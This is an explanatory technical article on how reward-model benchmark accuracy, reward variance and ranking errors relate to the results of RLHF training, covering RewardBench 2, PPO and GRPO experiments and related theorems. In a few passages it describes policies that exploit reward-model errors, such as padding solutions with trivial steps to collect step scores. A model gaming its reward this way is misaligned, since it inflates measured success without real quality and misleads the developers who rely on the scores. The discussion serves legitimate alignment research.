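| All | 17 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Without the three trained on flipped labels | 14 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| First row of the previous table only | 9 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The 0.7 correlation across all 17 reward models comes entirely from three that the team deliberately spoiled. Among the other 14, higher-scoring reward models tended to produce worse chatbots, mainly because the Llama-based ones scored highest and worked badly. Among the nine in the first row, the correlation is too weak to distinguish from zero.

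The first RewardBench and PPE's correctness tests share this weakness, since the Llama-based reward models also scored highest on them. In a later paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gains from policy gradient training.

The Ties test didn't predict chatbot quality better than ordinary accuracy either, at least in the few cases where the paper gives both figures. A Llama-based reward model that scored 69.1 on Ties produced a chatbot that scored 56.4, while two Tülu-based ones that scored 40.3 and 31.1 produced chatbots that scored 60.7 and 60.2.

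### Why the same score works for one use and not the other

In the best-of-N study, the reward model scored answers to the test questions, so ranking a correct solution to a GSM8K problem first directly raised the GSM8K result. In PPO, it scored answers to a different set of prompts, and the chatbot had to generalise from those to the test questions. Ivison and colleagues had found a similar gap on GSM8K.

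Best-of-N also leaves the chatbot unchanged, so a reward model only has to find a good answer among 16 ordinary ones. RewardBench 2 measures a similar ability, with one right answer among four, and Razin and colleagues have proved that perfect accuracy is optimal for best-of-N. In PPO, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, and the chatbot's answers change during training.

The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the Tülu chatbot's original answers, so they could evidently rate its writing well. They failed only when their scores were used for reinforcement learning.

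The levelling-off near 60 may come from the preference data, the prompts or the starting chatbot, since DPO on the Tülu data reached almost exactly the same level without a separate reward model. In that case, a better reward model could not help much. The team also reported the best checkpoint from several PPO settings for each reward model, which would hide some of the harm from a reward model that works only with careful tuning.

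### The lineage effect

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy, meaning the same series of successively trained models. The lineages in this experiment were closely related. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The team did not try less closely related models such as Qwen, because PPO is complicated to run when the reward model and the policy split text into different units.

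The reward model's base model had a large effect on chatbot scores. Three reward models built on Tülu and trained on both the Tülu and the Skywork data led to chatbots that scored 59.8 to 60.4. Two built on Llama Instruct and trained on the same data led to chatbots that scored 54.5 and 55.8, and a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

In a separate test, Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight chatbots to 977 prompts, and found that each family of reward models slightly favoured answers from chatbots in the same family. A fixed bonus for Llama's answers would not affect PPO, because every answer there comes from the Tülu policy. But if a reward model favours features typical of Llama's writing, PPO could push the Tülu policy towards them without making its answers better. The team did not test whether this happens.

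Nobody trained a Llama chatbot with these reward models, so the Llama-based ones may be poor for PPO with any policy. The PPE experiment gives some reason to doubt that the reward model and policy generally need to come from the same family, since its third-best Llama chatbot learned from labels by InternLM2 7B, a reward model from another family. However, that experiment used DPO, which may be less sensitive to such a mismatch.

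Training prompts mattered too. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had the right lineage and good RewardBench 2 scores, but their chatbots scored one to four points below those in the first row.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, since a reward model that scored 72.6 on the benchmark barely improved the chatbot.

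The evidence that accuracy is necessary is weaker because it comes from three reward models trained with flipped labels, and flipping labels damages everything about a reward model, not just its accuracy. One of them, which scored 41.4 on the benchmark, still raised the chatbot's score from 54.1 to 56.4, as much as the best Llama-based reward model did. A low score on a general benchmark also doesn't have to mean low accuracy on the prompts used in training, so the reward model that scored 49.8 may have rated the answers generated during PPO quite accurately. In this experiment, then, benchmark scores were useful for ruling out a very bad reward model but not for choosing between decent ones.

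The benchmark developers' practical advice follows from the lineage effect. Someone who needs a reward model for PPO should "take the recipe" of a high-scoring one and apply it to their own model rather than download the finished checkpoint. For best-of-N or data filtering, choosing directly from the leaderboard is reasonable, as Nathan Lambert, one of the developers, told VentureBeat in *Your AI models are failing in production*.

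The comparison between the Llama-based and Tülu-based reward models supports this advice. With the same training data, switching to a reward model from the policy's own lineage lowered the RewardBench 2 score by about four points but raised the chatbot's score after PPO by about five. However, copying a recipe's training data can make the chatbot worse. On one Tülu model, the best recipe using only Skywork data scored 66.7 on the benchmark, compared with 63.5 for the best using only Tülu data, yet the reward models trained only on Skywork data produced worse chatbots. A developer would therefore have to adapt the prompts as well as the starting model.

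Many developers train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes raised accuracy, and four of the nine reward models in the first row were trained for two or three passes with no visible harm in PPO. This does not rule out damage from the ten or twenty passes that Chen and colleagues may have used in their work on the accuracy paradox.

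### Newer scores and benchmarks

Skywork V2 8B was still near the top a year later, with the second-best RewardBench 2 score (84.1) in a comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026). Averages hide large differences between domains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a judge that works from written criteria. It scores 81.9 on precise instruction following, where a Skywork reward model scores 64.1, but 72.4 on safety, where the Skywork model scores 96.7.

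Developers of newer benchmarks increasingly check whether their scores predict anything. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of psychological counselling, and uses 118 cases of six sessions each. The preferred answer is what the counsellor in the case said. Language models wrote the rejected answers to imitate 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as not being listened to. On a sample of pairs, three licensed practitioners agreed with the preferred answer 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

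The ranking differs sharply from that of RewardBench 2. Skywork V2 8B came 14th of 16, while a Llama-based reward model that Malik and colleagues had released came first. The Llama-based model ranked 86.5% of pairs correctly but picked the right answer from five only 67.0% of the time. Zhou and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that tests on pairs overestimate reward models. But a model with normally distributed errors and 86.5% accuracy on pairs would also pick the right answer from five about 67% of the time, so the two figures may reflect the same level of skill.

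To check the benchmark's usefulness, the PRMB study had reward models choose the best of 16 answers from four small chatbots. It scored the chosen answers by their similarity to a counsellor's actual reply, using an automatic text comparison called BERTScore. The results had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with PRMB scores and 0.63 with RewardBench 2 scores. The reported p-values imply that only nine reward models were tested, too few to tell these correlations apart. PRMB also treats counsellors' replies as the right answers, so some agreement with the BERTScore results was likely from the start. The study did not include reinforcement learning.

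The best evidence that a benchmark can predict the results of reinforcement learning comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, covers knowledge, values, safety and language in ten cultures, and each item has one right answer among four. They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with GRPO, using 17 reward models built on various base models, and tested the resulting models on three multilingual sets of cultural questions. CARB accuracy predicted performance with an r² above 0.6, compared with below 0.1 for M-RewardBench, a translation of the first RewardBench.

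This result is much better than the one Malik and colleagues got with PPO, even though the starting chatbot and the number of reward models were the same. The most likely reason is that CARB tests the skill the final evaluation measures. The chatbot may also have had more room to improve on cultural questions than on the general tests. But the comparison with M-RewardBench does not isolate the effect of matching the benchmark's subject to the evaluation's, because M-RewardBench also has an older design with only two answers per prompt.

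### Reward models that grade each step

Solutions to mathematics or programming problems have many steps, and a reward model can grade them one at a time. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. A process reward model scores step i from the problem and the steps so far:

r_i = R(problem, steps 1 to i − 1, step i).

Paying people to label the steps is expensive, so developers often estimate the labels, for example by letting a model continue from each step and checking whether it reaches the right answer. Such a label measures the chance of eventual success, which differs from whether the step is correct because a model can recover from a mistake.

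*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the evidence on both kinds. When the chatbot stays fixed, process reward models are often better at choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search, if their step labels are reliable. A search can drop a solution at its first bad step and use the saved computing power on more promising ones.

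The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better. Step scores tend to be noisier, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Suppose training adds up the step scores, each at most 1, and the reward model gives 0.9 to any true but trivial statement. A solution padded to ten such steps scores 9, while a good five-step solution scores at most 5. The policy can therefore learn to pad its answers even if the reward model grades nearly every step correctly.

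## A perfectly accurate reward model that teaches slowly

In policy gradient training, the gaps between a reward model's scores matter as well as their order, but the Llama 2 claim assumes that only the order matters. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still improve the chatbot arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the chatbot is likely to produce. Their experiments agree with the theory, but they depend heavily on one reward model that the team built to rank accurately and improve the chatbot slowly.

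### Reward variance

For a prompt x and a policy π, the reward variance is

Var(r) = E over y from π(· | x) of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²,

where r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the policy. Answers that the policy often gives count most, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one chatbot and a low variance for another.

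Suppose a policy answers a prompt with A or B about equally often, and with C once in a million times. A is truly the best answer and C the worst. The policy stores a number θ for each answer, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each e^θ by the sum of them all. The slope of the average score with respect to an answer's logit is then π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), and training changes each logit in proportion to its slope:

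| Answer | Probability | Score from model 1 | Slope | Score from model 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.005 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.000001 | −1 | −0.0000015 | 1 | 0.000001 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 ranks the worst answer first, so it gets only one pair right. But its slopes for A and B are 90 times as steep, and with very small training steps, a policy trained on it reaches a 90% share of A answers 90 times as fast. The reward variance is about 0.0001 for model 1 and 0.81 for model 2.

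Model 1 uses nearly all of its range to separate A and B from C, which the policy hardly ever gives. Model 2's mistake about C has almost no effect at first, for the same reason. But if training continued long enough without a KL penalty, model 2 would lead the policy to give C.

### Three theorems

The first theorem gives a minimum for the time t that training needs to raise average quality by a chosen amount:

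t ≥ c · (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The average covers the training prompts and uses the policy as it was before training. If the reward variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

Low reward variance makes the gradient small, as in the example. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small. The policy therefore stays close to its starting point for some time, and no measure of its answers can change much while it does. This is why the bound applies to the ground truth reward as well as to the reward model's scores.

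The constant c depends on the size of the improvement, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length L, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. It has 8L² in the denominator, which is about two million for answers of up to 512 tokens, so the bound is far too loose to predict how long a real run will take. The slowdown can also be greater than the cube root of the ratio between the variances. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of about 8,100, which has a cube root of about 20, but training was 90 times slower.

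The second theorem compares two reward models that exist for any starting policy. One is perfectly accurate, but a given improvement in ground truth reward takes arbitrarily long with it. The other is almost wholly inaccurate, but the same improvement takes time on the order of 1/p, where p is the starting policy's probability of giving a particular good answer. The slow model ranks all answers correctly but scores them all between zero and some tiny number. The fast model gives the good answer a score of 1 and all other answers low scores in the wrong order. It correctly ranks only the pairs that contain the good answer, so its accuracy is at most 2/M with M possible answers, or 0.2% with 1,000.

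A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so at nearly every level some reward models are fast and others are slow. The result therefore doesn't mean that accuracy slows training down. The fast model is fast only if the policy is already reasonably competent, because 1/p is enormous if the policy almost never gives the good answer.

The third theorem implies that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every chatbot, because how quickly a reward model teaches depends on the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has two good answers. One reward model gives the first answer a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for the second answer. A policy that often gives the first answer and almost never the second will improve quickly with the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly with the second. The reverse is true for a policy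 with the opposite tendencies, even if both policies start with the same average quality. This may partly explain the lineage effect in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

The second and third theorems hold only for tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every answer to every prompt. In a real language model, answers share parameters, so training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones, and progress on one prompt can carry over to another. All three theorems also assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. That probably makes low reward variance more harmful, because the sampling noise can be larger than a small gradient.

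### Why best-of-N escapes the problem

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Because it orders all answers correctly, its highest-scoring answer among any N is the best of them. When the policy in the example generates both A and B, model 1 picks A, and a gap of 0.02 works as well as a gap of 1.8. Best-of-N involves no training, so the speed of learning doesn't matter.

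The proof covers only perfect accuracy. Below 100%, a less accurate reward model can still select better answers if its mistakes are less serious, as in the earlier example with 16 answers. Standard DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model also ignores the size of the gaps between the model's scores, which may help explain why accuracy predicted users' votes fairly well in the PPE experiment.

### Six reward models for one chatbot

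To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on 10,000 examples and then trained it with RLOO on 8,284 prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground truth reward and to label training pairs for five reward models of their own. The five differed in how many of their training pairs were on-policy.

The sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself, with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so accuracy is still perfect, but those prompts give almost no training signal.

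| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on on-policy pairs | Accuracy on off-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| *Ground truth reward* | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

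Training on the flat reward model raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, each covering only half of the prompts, training on a learned reward model even raised the ground truth reward faster than training on the ground truth reward itself.

The team then calculated how well each property predicted the improvement in ground truth reward after one epoch, and repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, in four variations. The combined measure is the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy itself averaged over on-policy and off-policy pairs. These are the Pearson correlations:

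| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling of scores | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

With six reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation for reward variance exceeded that only in the first experiment. Variance predicted the increase in the reward model's own score much better, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. This fits the theory, because variance determines how fast training can change the policy, while accuracy affects whether the change improves it.

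The correlation for on-policy accuracy in the first row is negative because of the flat reward model, which was designed to have perfect accuracy. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy had a correlation of 0.999. Without the flat model, the two would have predicted the improvement about equally well, and it would have been impossible to tell which was responsible. The experiment confirms that an accurate, flat reward model is a poor choice for policy gradient training, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

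Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies their variance by 100, so the team first rescaled each reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The reward variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which cancel out in the advantages. The ground truth reward has a low reward variance because about three-quarters of its total variance comes from differences between prompts.

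For the last row of the correlation table, the team instead rescaled each reward model by its average variance within prompts. This made the average reward variance the same for all six, so the first theorem gives no reason to expect a difference in speed. The original variances still had a correlation of 0.94 with the increase in the reward models' own scores. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship doesn't depend on the method of rescaling. It could also mean that the original variances reflect something else about these reward models, such as how evenly the signal is spread over the prompts.

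### What accuracy still buys

The faster start with a less accurate reward model did not last. When Razin and colleagues continued training, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner for policies trained with the learned reward models than for those trained on the ground truth reward itself, and in some cases could fall as the policy exploited the reward models' errors. Reward models with high accuracy on off-policy pairs but low accuracy on on-policy pairs were especially prone to this. The model trained only on off-policy pairs had the best off-policy accuracy of the five, so it would have ranked first among them on a benchmark made of other models' answers.

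At a given level of ground truth reward, the policy trained with the flat reward model also had a much smaller KL divergence from the starting policy than those trained with less accurate models. This is useful if developers want to preserve abilities that the reward model does not measure. A developer with little computing power may therefore prefer the reward model with more variance, and one who can train for longer may prefer the more accurate one.

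### Public reward models and different policies

The third theorem predicts that the best reward model depends on the policy. To check this, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores were 90.9 for GRM-Llama, 88.4 for GRM-Gemma, 74.5 for RM-Tulu and 65.4 for RM-Gemma. The table gives the increase in ground truth reward after two epochs of RLOO:

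| Starting policy | GRM-Llama | GRM-Gemma | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

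The best reward model depends on the policy, although some differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In the last row, for example, all four results are practically equal.

Reward variance predicted these results poorly. RM-Gemma had the highest variance for all six policies, and its own score rose the most every time. Yet it never produced the best policy and produced the worst in four of the six cases, because its on-policy accuracy was only 64% to 68%, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the best policy in four cases. All of these reward models had much higher variance than the one built for the first experiment, and once variance is high enough, accuracy seems to matter more.

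### Whether GRPO removes the effect

GRPO appears to solve the problem by dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores. With two answers per prompt, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same two advantages as 0.9 and −0.9, so apart from the KL penalty, only the order of the scores affects training. GRPO would also undo the multiplication by 0.001 that made the sixth reward model flat.

Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO with two answers per prompt, but only with the four public reward models, so they did not test whether it speeds up training with the flat one. The best reward model still differed between policies. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma raised the ground truth reward by 0.131 and GRM-Llama by only 0.067. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRM-Llama raised it slightly more, by 0.159 compared with 0.150 for GRM-Gemma. The size of the reward gaps can't explain the Pythia result, because GRPO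 removed differences in gap size. Ranking accuracy can't explain it either, because both reward models ranked 70.0% of that policy's pairs correctly. They may have made their mistakes on different pairs.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify the reward model's errors. When a reward model gives several answers nearly the same score, its ranking of them is often little better than guessing, as the Llama 2 helpfulness model's was on near ties. These prompts would otherwise hardly affect the policy, but the division makes them count as much as prompts with clear differences. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe each score as true quality plus random error, and point out that the division enlarges the error whenever the answers are close in quality.

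They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and one of the Athene reward models. Leaving out the division raised the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on a set of creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. Leaving it out made little difference on mathematics problems whose answers were checked exactly. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* describes a similar fault in image generation.

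That 2026 paper explains that common image reward models give very similar scores to images made from the same prompt. GRPO then magnifies the trivial differences between those scores, and the score keeps rising while the images get worse.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also help. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It proves that the objective curves less sharply for prompts with low reward variance, so training can safely take larger steps on them, and the division makes those steps larger. In experiments on school and competition mathematics, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion. These rewards are exact, so there is no error for the division to magnify, and the result doesn't conflict with the one from Li and colleagues.

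### Methods that raise reward variance

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the obvious remedy, multiplying all the scores by a constant, didn't change the pattern of their results. Scaling the scores magnifies the sampling noise in the gradient along with the signal. They suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between good and bad answers, as the margin term in Llama 2's loss did.

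*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that changes the scores after the reward model has produced them. For each group of answers, the method makes the variance of the scores as high as possible while keeping the same average, staying within fixed limits and never reversing the order of two answers. The new scores have at most three different values. For example, if four equally likely answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, their new scores are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0.

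In tests with Pythia and two public reward models, with ArmoRM as the ground truth, this version of GRPO raised the ground truth reward faster than ordinary GRPO. The explanation is less clear than the title suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any overall increase in variance and leaves only the change in spacing between rewards. In the example, the third answer's advantage falls from 0.24 to −0.94, although the reward model rated it almost as highly as the second. The method never reverses the order of two answers, but it can erase a real difference between them or exaggerate a trivial one.

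Other methods leave the scores alone and choose prompts whose answers receive varied scores. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training prompts for AI agents into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradient in each. The part of the gradient that comes from the reward grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the part that comes from the KL penalty and a similar term for keeping answers varied was the same in all six. On low-variance prompts, the updates therefore had little to do with the quality of the answers, and the agents drifted towards stock reasoning that ignored the details of the task. Keeping only the highest-variance prompts in each round improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

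*MMR1* (2025), which applies a similar method to problems with images, proves that the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This complements the first theorem by Razin and colleagues. *VCRL* (2025) also selects prompts by variance and reports higher rewards than ordinary GRPO for two Qwen models. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends the idea to instructions without a checkable answer, where a language model grades the answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria.

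Selecting for variance is safest when the rewards are exact. With a learned reward model, a wide spread of scores may mean that the model is making large errors, as RM-Gemma's results show. Rubrics raise the same difficulty. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that merging all criteria into one score lowered average reward variance to 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the accuracy criteria alone, and proposed training on one group of criteria at a time. But averaging also cancels some of the judge's random errors, so part of the lost variance may have been noise. *RAR^2* (2026) tries to separate noise from useful variance by asking the judge for several verdicts on each criterion and dropping criteria with unreliable verdicts. The resulting policies outperformed strong alternatives on three benchmarks, and the training signal agreed more closely with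 experts' assessments.

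## Ranking errors that do no harm or help

Ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in the best-of-N example with 16 answers, some did much more harm than others. In policy gradient training, some mistakes do no harm and others speed up learning. Shang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, and use the result to design a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm. This version usually predicts training results better than ordinary accuracy does, but still not well.

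### Which answers gain probability

Policy gradient training changes an answer's logit at the rate π(y)A(y), where A(y) is the answer's advantage over the policy's average score. Because probabilities add up to 1, an answer becomes more likely only if its logit rises faster than the policy's average logit:

d/dt log π(y) = π(y)A(y) − Σ over all answers y′ of π(y′)²A(y′).

If an answer scores below the policy's average, its logit falls, and the order of such answers matters little. The logit of a common answer that scores slightly above average can rise faster than that of a rare answer that scores far above average. The rare answer then loses probability, even if it has the highest score.

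Shang and colleagues use this to sort a reward model's errors by their effect:

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores too high, but still below the policy's average | Harmless, because its logit falls anyway |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives has the wrong score | Harmless for a while, because it hardly affects the update |
| A mediocre answer that the policy often gives scores low | Can help, because the policy doesn't get stuck on it |
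| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy can learn to give it |
| A bad but common answer scores above average, though below the best one | Harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it |

The proof guarantees that a rare answer is harmless if its probability is below a threshold, but that threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. A rare answer with a very high score can still come to dominate later in training.

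### How training on the true reward can stall

The paper's example has five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. In one version, the policy starts with a 5% chance of giving the best answer and a 50% chance of giving the mediocre one. The wrong reward differs from the true one only in giving the mediocre answer −1. At the start, the formula above gives these rates of change in log-probability:

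| Answer | Probability | True reward | Rate of change | Wrong reward | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | −0.085 | 1 | +0.122 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.265 | −1 | −0.023 |
| Each bad one | 15% | −1 | −0.285 | −1 | +0.012 |

With the true reward, the average score is 0, so the best answer has an advantage of 1 and the mediocre answer has an advantage of 0.8. But the mediocre answer is ten times as likely, so its logit rises eight times as fast, and the best answer loses probability. With the wrong reward, only the best answer scores above average.

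The gap grows as training continues. With the paper's step size of 0.1, training on the wrong reward raises the best answer's probability to 90% in about 150 steps. After 700 steps of training on the true reward, that probability has dropped below 0.4%, and the mediocre answer's has reached 99%.

Escaping from there is slow because, once the bad answers have practically disappeared, the best answer's probability p grows at a rate of 0.4p²(1 − p)², which is about 250 times slower at p = 0.3% than at p = 5%. Yet the true reward ranks all ten pairs of answers correctly, while the wrong one ranks only seven correctly because it ties the mediocre answer with the three bad ones. The wrong reward also has lower variance at the start, 0.19 compared with 0.82, so initial variance doesn't explain its advantage.

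*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that bad answers help cause the stall by lowering the average score, which gives the mediocre answer a positive advantage. When the best, mediocre and bad answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that nearly always gives the mediocre answer moves towards the best one only if the best is at least four times as likely as the bad one. Starting from probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94% respectively, ordinary policy gradient moved towards the mediocre answer and took over 7,000 steps to escape.

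Their remedy keeps the reward the same but multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by σ(A(y) · (−log π(y))/η), where η is a constant, so rare answers with below-average scores have almost no influence. The policy then escaped much faster. Underrating a mediocre answer therefore helps only with some training algorithms.

### The theorem and its conditions

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best answer starts with probability p, training on the true reward takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13) to get close to the best possible reward, while training on the wrong reward takes at most on the order of 1/p. The difference grows without limit as p approaches zero.

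The theorem requires one best answer, one mediocre answer with a positive reward, and bad answers that all have the same reward, which must be zero or lower. It also restricts the starting policy. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the policy must initially give the best answer a probability below about one in a million and the bad answers a combined probability between 4% and 8%, which leaves more than 90% for the mediocre answer. The five-answer example is far outside these limits, yet training still stalls, which suggests that the conditions are stricter than necessary.

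The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows as p^(−1/13), so it doubles only when the best answer becomes 8,192 times rarer. These are bounds, and the actual ratio can be much larger.

The proof covers linear softmax policies, in which each answer has a fixed list of numbers, called its feature vector, and training adjusts only the weights on those numbers. It considers a single prompt and assumes that the feature vectors are at right angles to each other, so raising one answer's logit leaves the others unchanged. In a real chatbot, training also changes the features.

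Shang and colleagues relax the right-angle assumption and find that a helpful error can become harmful. If the best and mediocre answers have similar features, as they might when the mediocre answer is an incomplete version of the best one, learning the mediocre answer also raises the best one's logit. Giving the mediocre answer a low score can then prevent the policy from ever getting close to the best possible reward. If their features point in opposite directions, learning the mediocre answer lowers the best one's logit, and in some cases the policy never recovers, even with the true reward. Whether underrating a mediocre answer will help therefore depends on the answers' features as well as their scores.

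### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers rarely know an answer's true reward, so they can't sort every error into these categories. But they can check whether a wrongly ranked answer scores below the policy's average. Harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as right if

r(x, rejected) < max{r(x, preferred), r̄(x)},

where r̄(x) is the policy's average score for the prompt, which the team estimated from ten answers. Ordinary accuracy leaves out r̄(x). Here are two reward models on five pairs, with a policy average of 0 for every prompt:

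| Pair | Model 1: preferred, rejected | Model 2: preferred, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 3 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5, 0 |
| 4 | 1, −1 | −2, −1 |
| 5 | 0.5, 2 | −1, −0.5 |
| *Ordinary accuracy* | 80% | 60% |
| *Harm-aware accuracy* | 80% | 100% |

Model 1 makes one mistake, but the rejected answer scores well above the policy's average, so training would make that answer more likely. Model 2 makes two mistakes, and in both cases the rejected answer scores below average.

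Harm-aware accuracy can't be lower than ordinary accuracy, and it can overstate how good a reward model is. If the preferred answer in pair 4 is excellent, model 2's score of −2 harms the policy by discouraging that answer, but the pair still counts as right.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. They repeated every run three times. They used ArmoRM as the ground truth reward to label the test pairs and judge the policies. To make the reward models comparable, they rescaled the scores in each training batch to the same mean and spread.

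The published results give roughly the following Spearman correlations with the increase in ground truth reward. The last two columns give the share of the best available increase that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy of each kind:

| Policy | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, ordinary | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
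| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | just under 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy gave stronger correlations for the two Llama policies and made little difference to the others. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. The team also tried giving more weight to pairs of answers that the policy was likely to produce, but this didn't consistently help.

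The two measures were almost identical for the Qwen policy, a base model with no training as a chatbot. Its answers apparently scored so low on average that hardly any rejected answer scored lower. The new measure can therefore improve on ordinary accuracy only if the policy writes answers about as good as those in the test pairs.

Neither measure would have shown a developer that InternLM2 1.8B could make a policy worse. It ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly, a higher share than seven of the other 12 reward models, and improved the OLMo policy more than any other reward model did. But it lowered the ground truth reward of the smaller Llama policy by 1.9 points, while every other reward model raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. It also made the Qwen policy worse.

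The simulated ground truth may have odd preferences, so the team also had GPT-4-series models compare each trained policy's answers with those of its starting policy. The smaller Llama policy trained with InternLM2 1.8B won only 0.9% of these comparisons, confirming its collapse. For the smaller Llama policy, the correlation with win rates was about 0 for ordinary accuracy and 0.55 for harm-aware accuracy. For the other three policies, the two correlations differed by at most 0.03, and both were negative for the larger Llama policy and OLMo. These win rates come from one run per reward model, so they're noisier than the main results.

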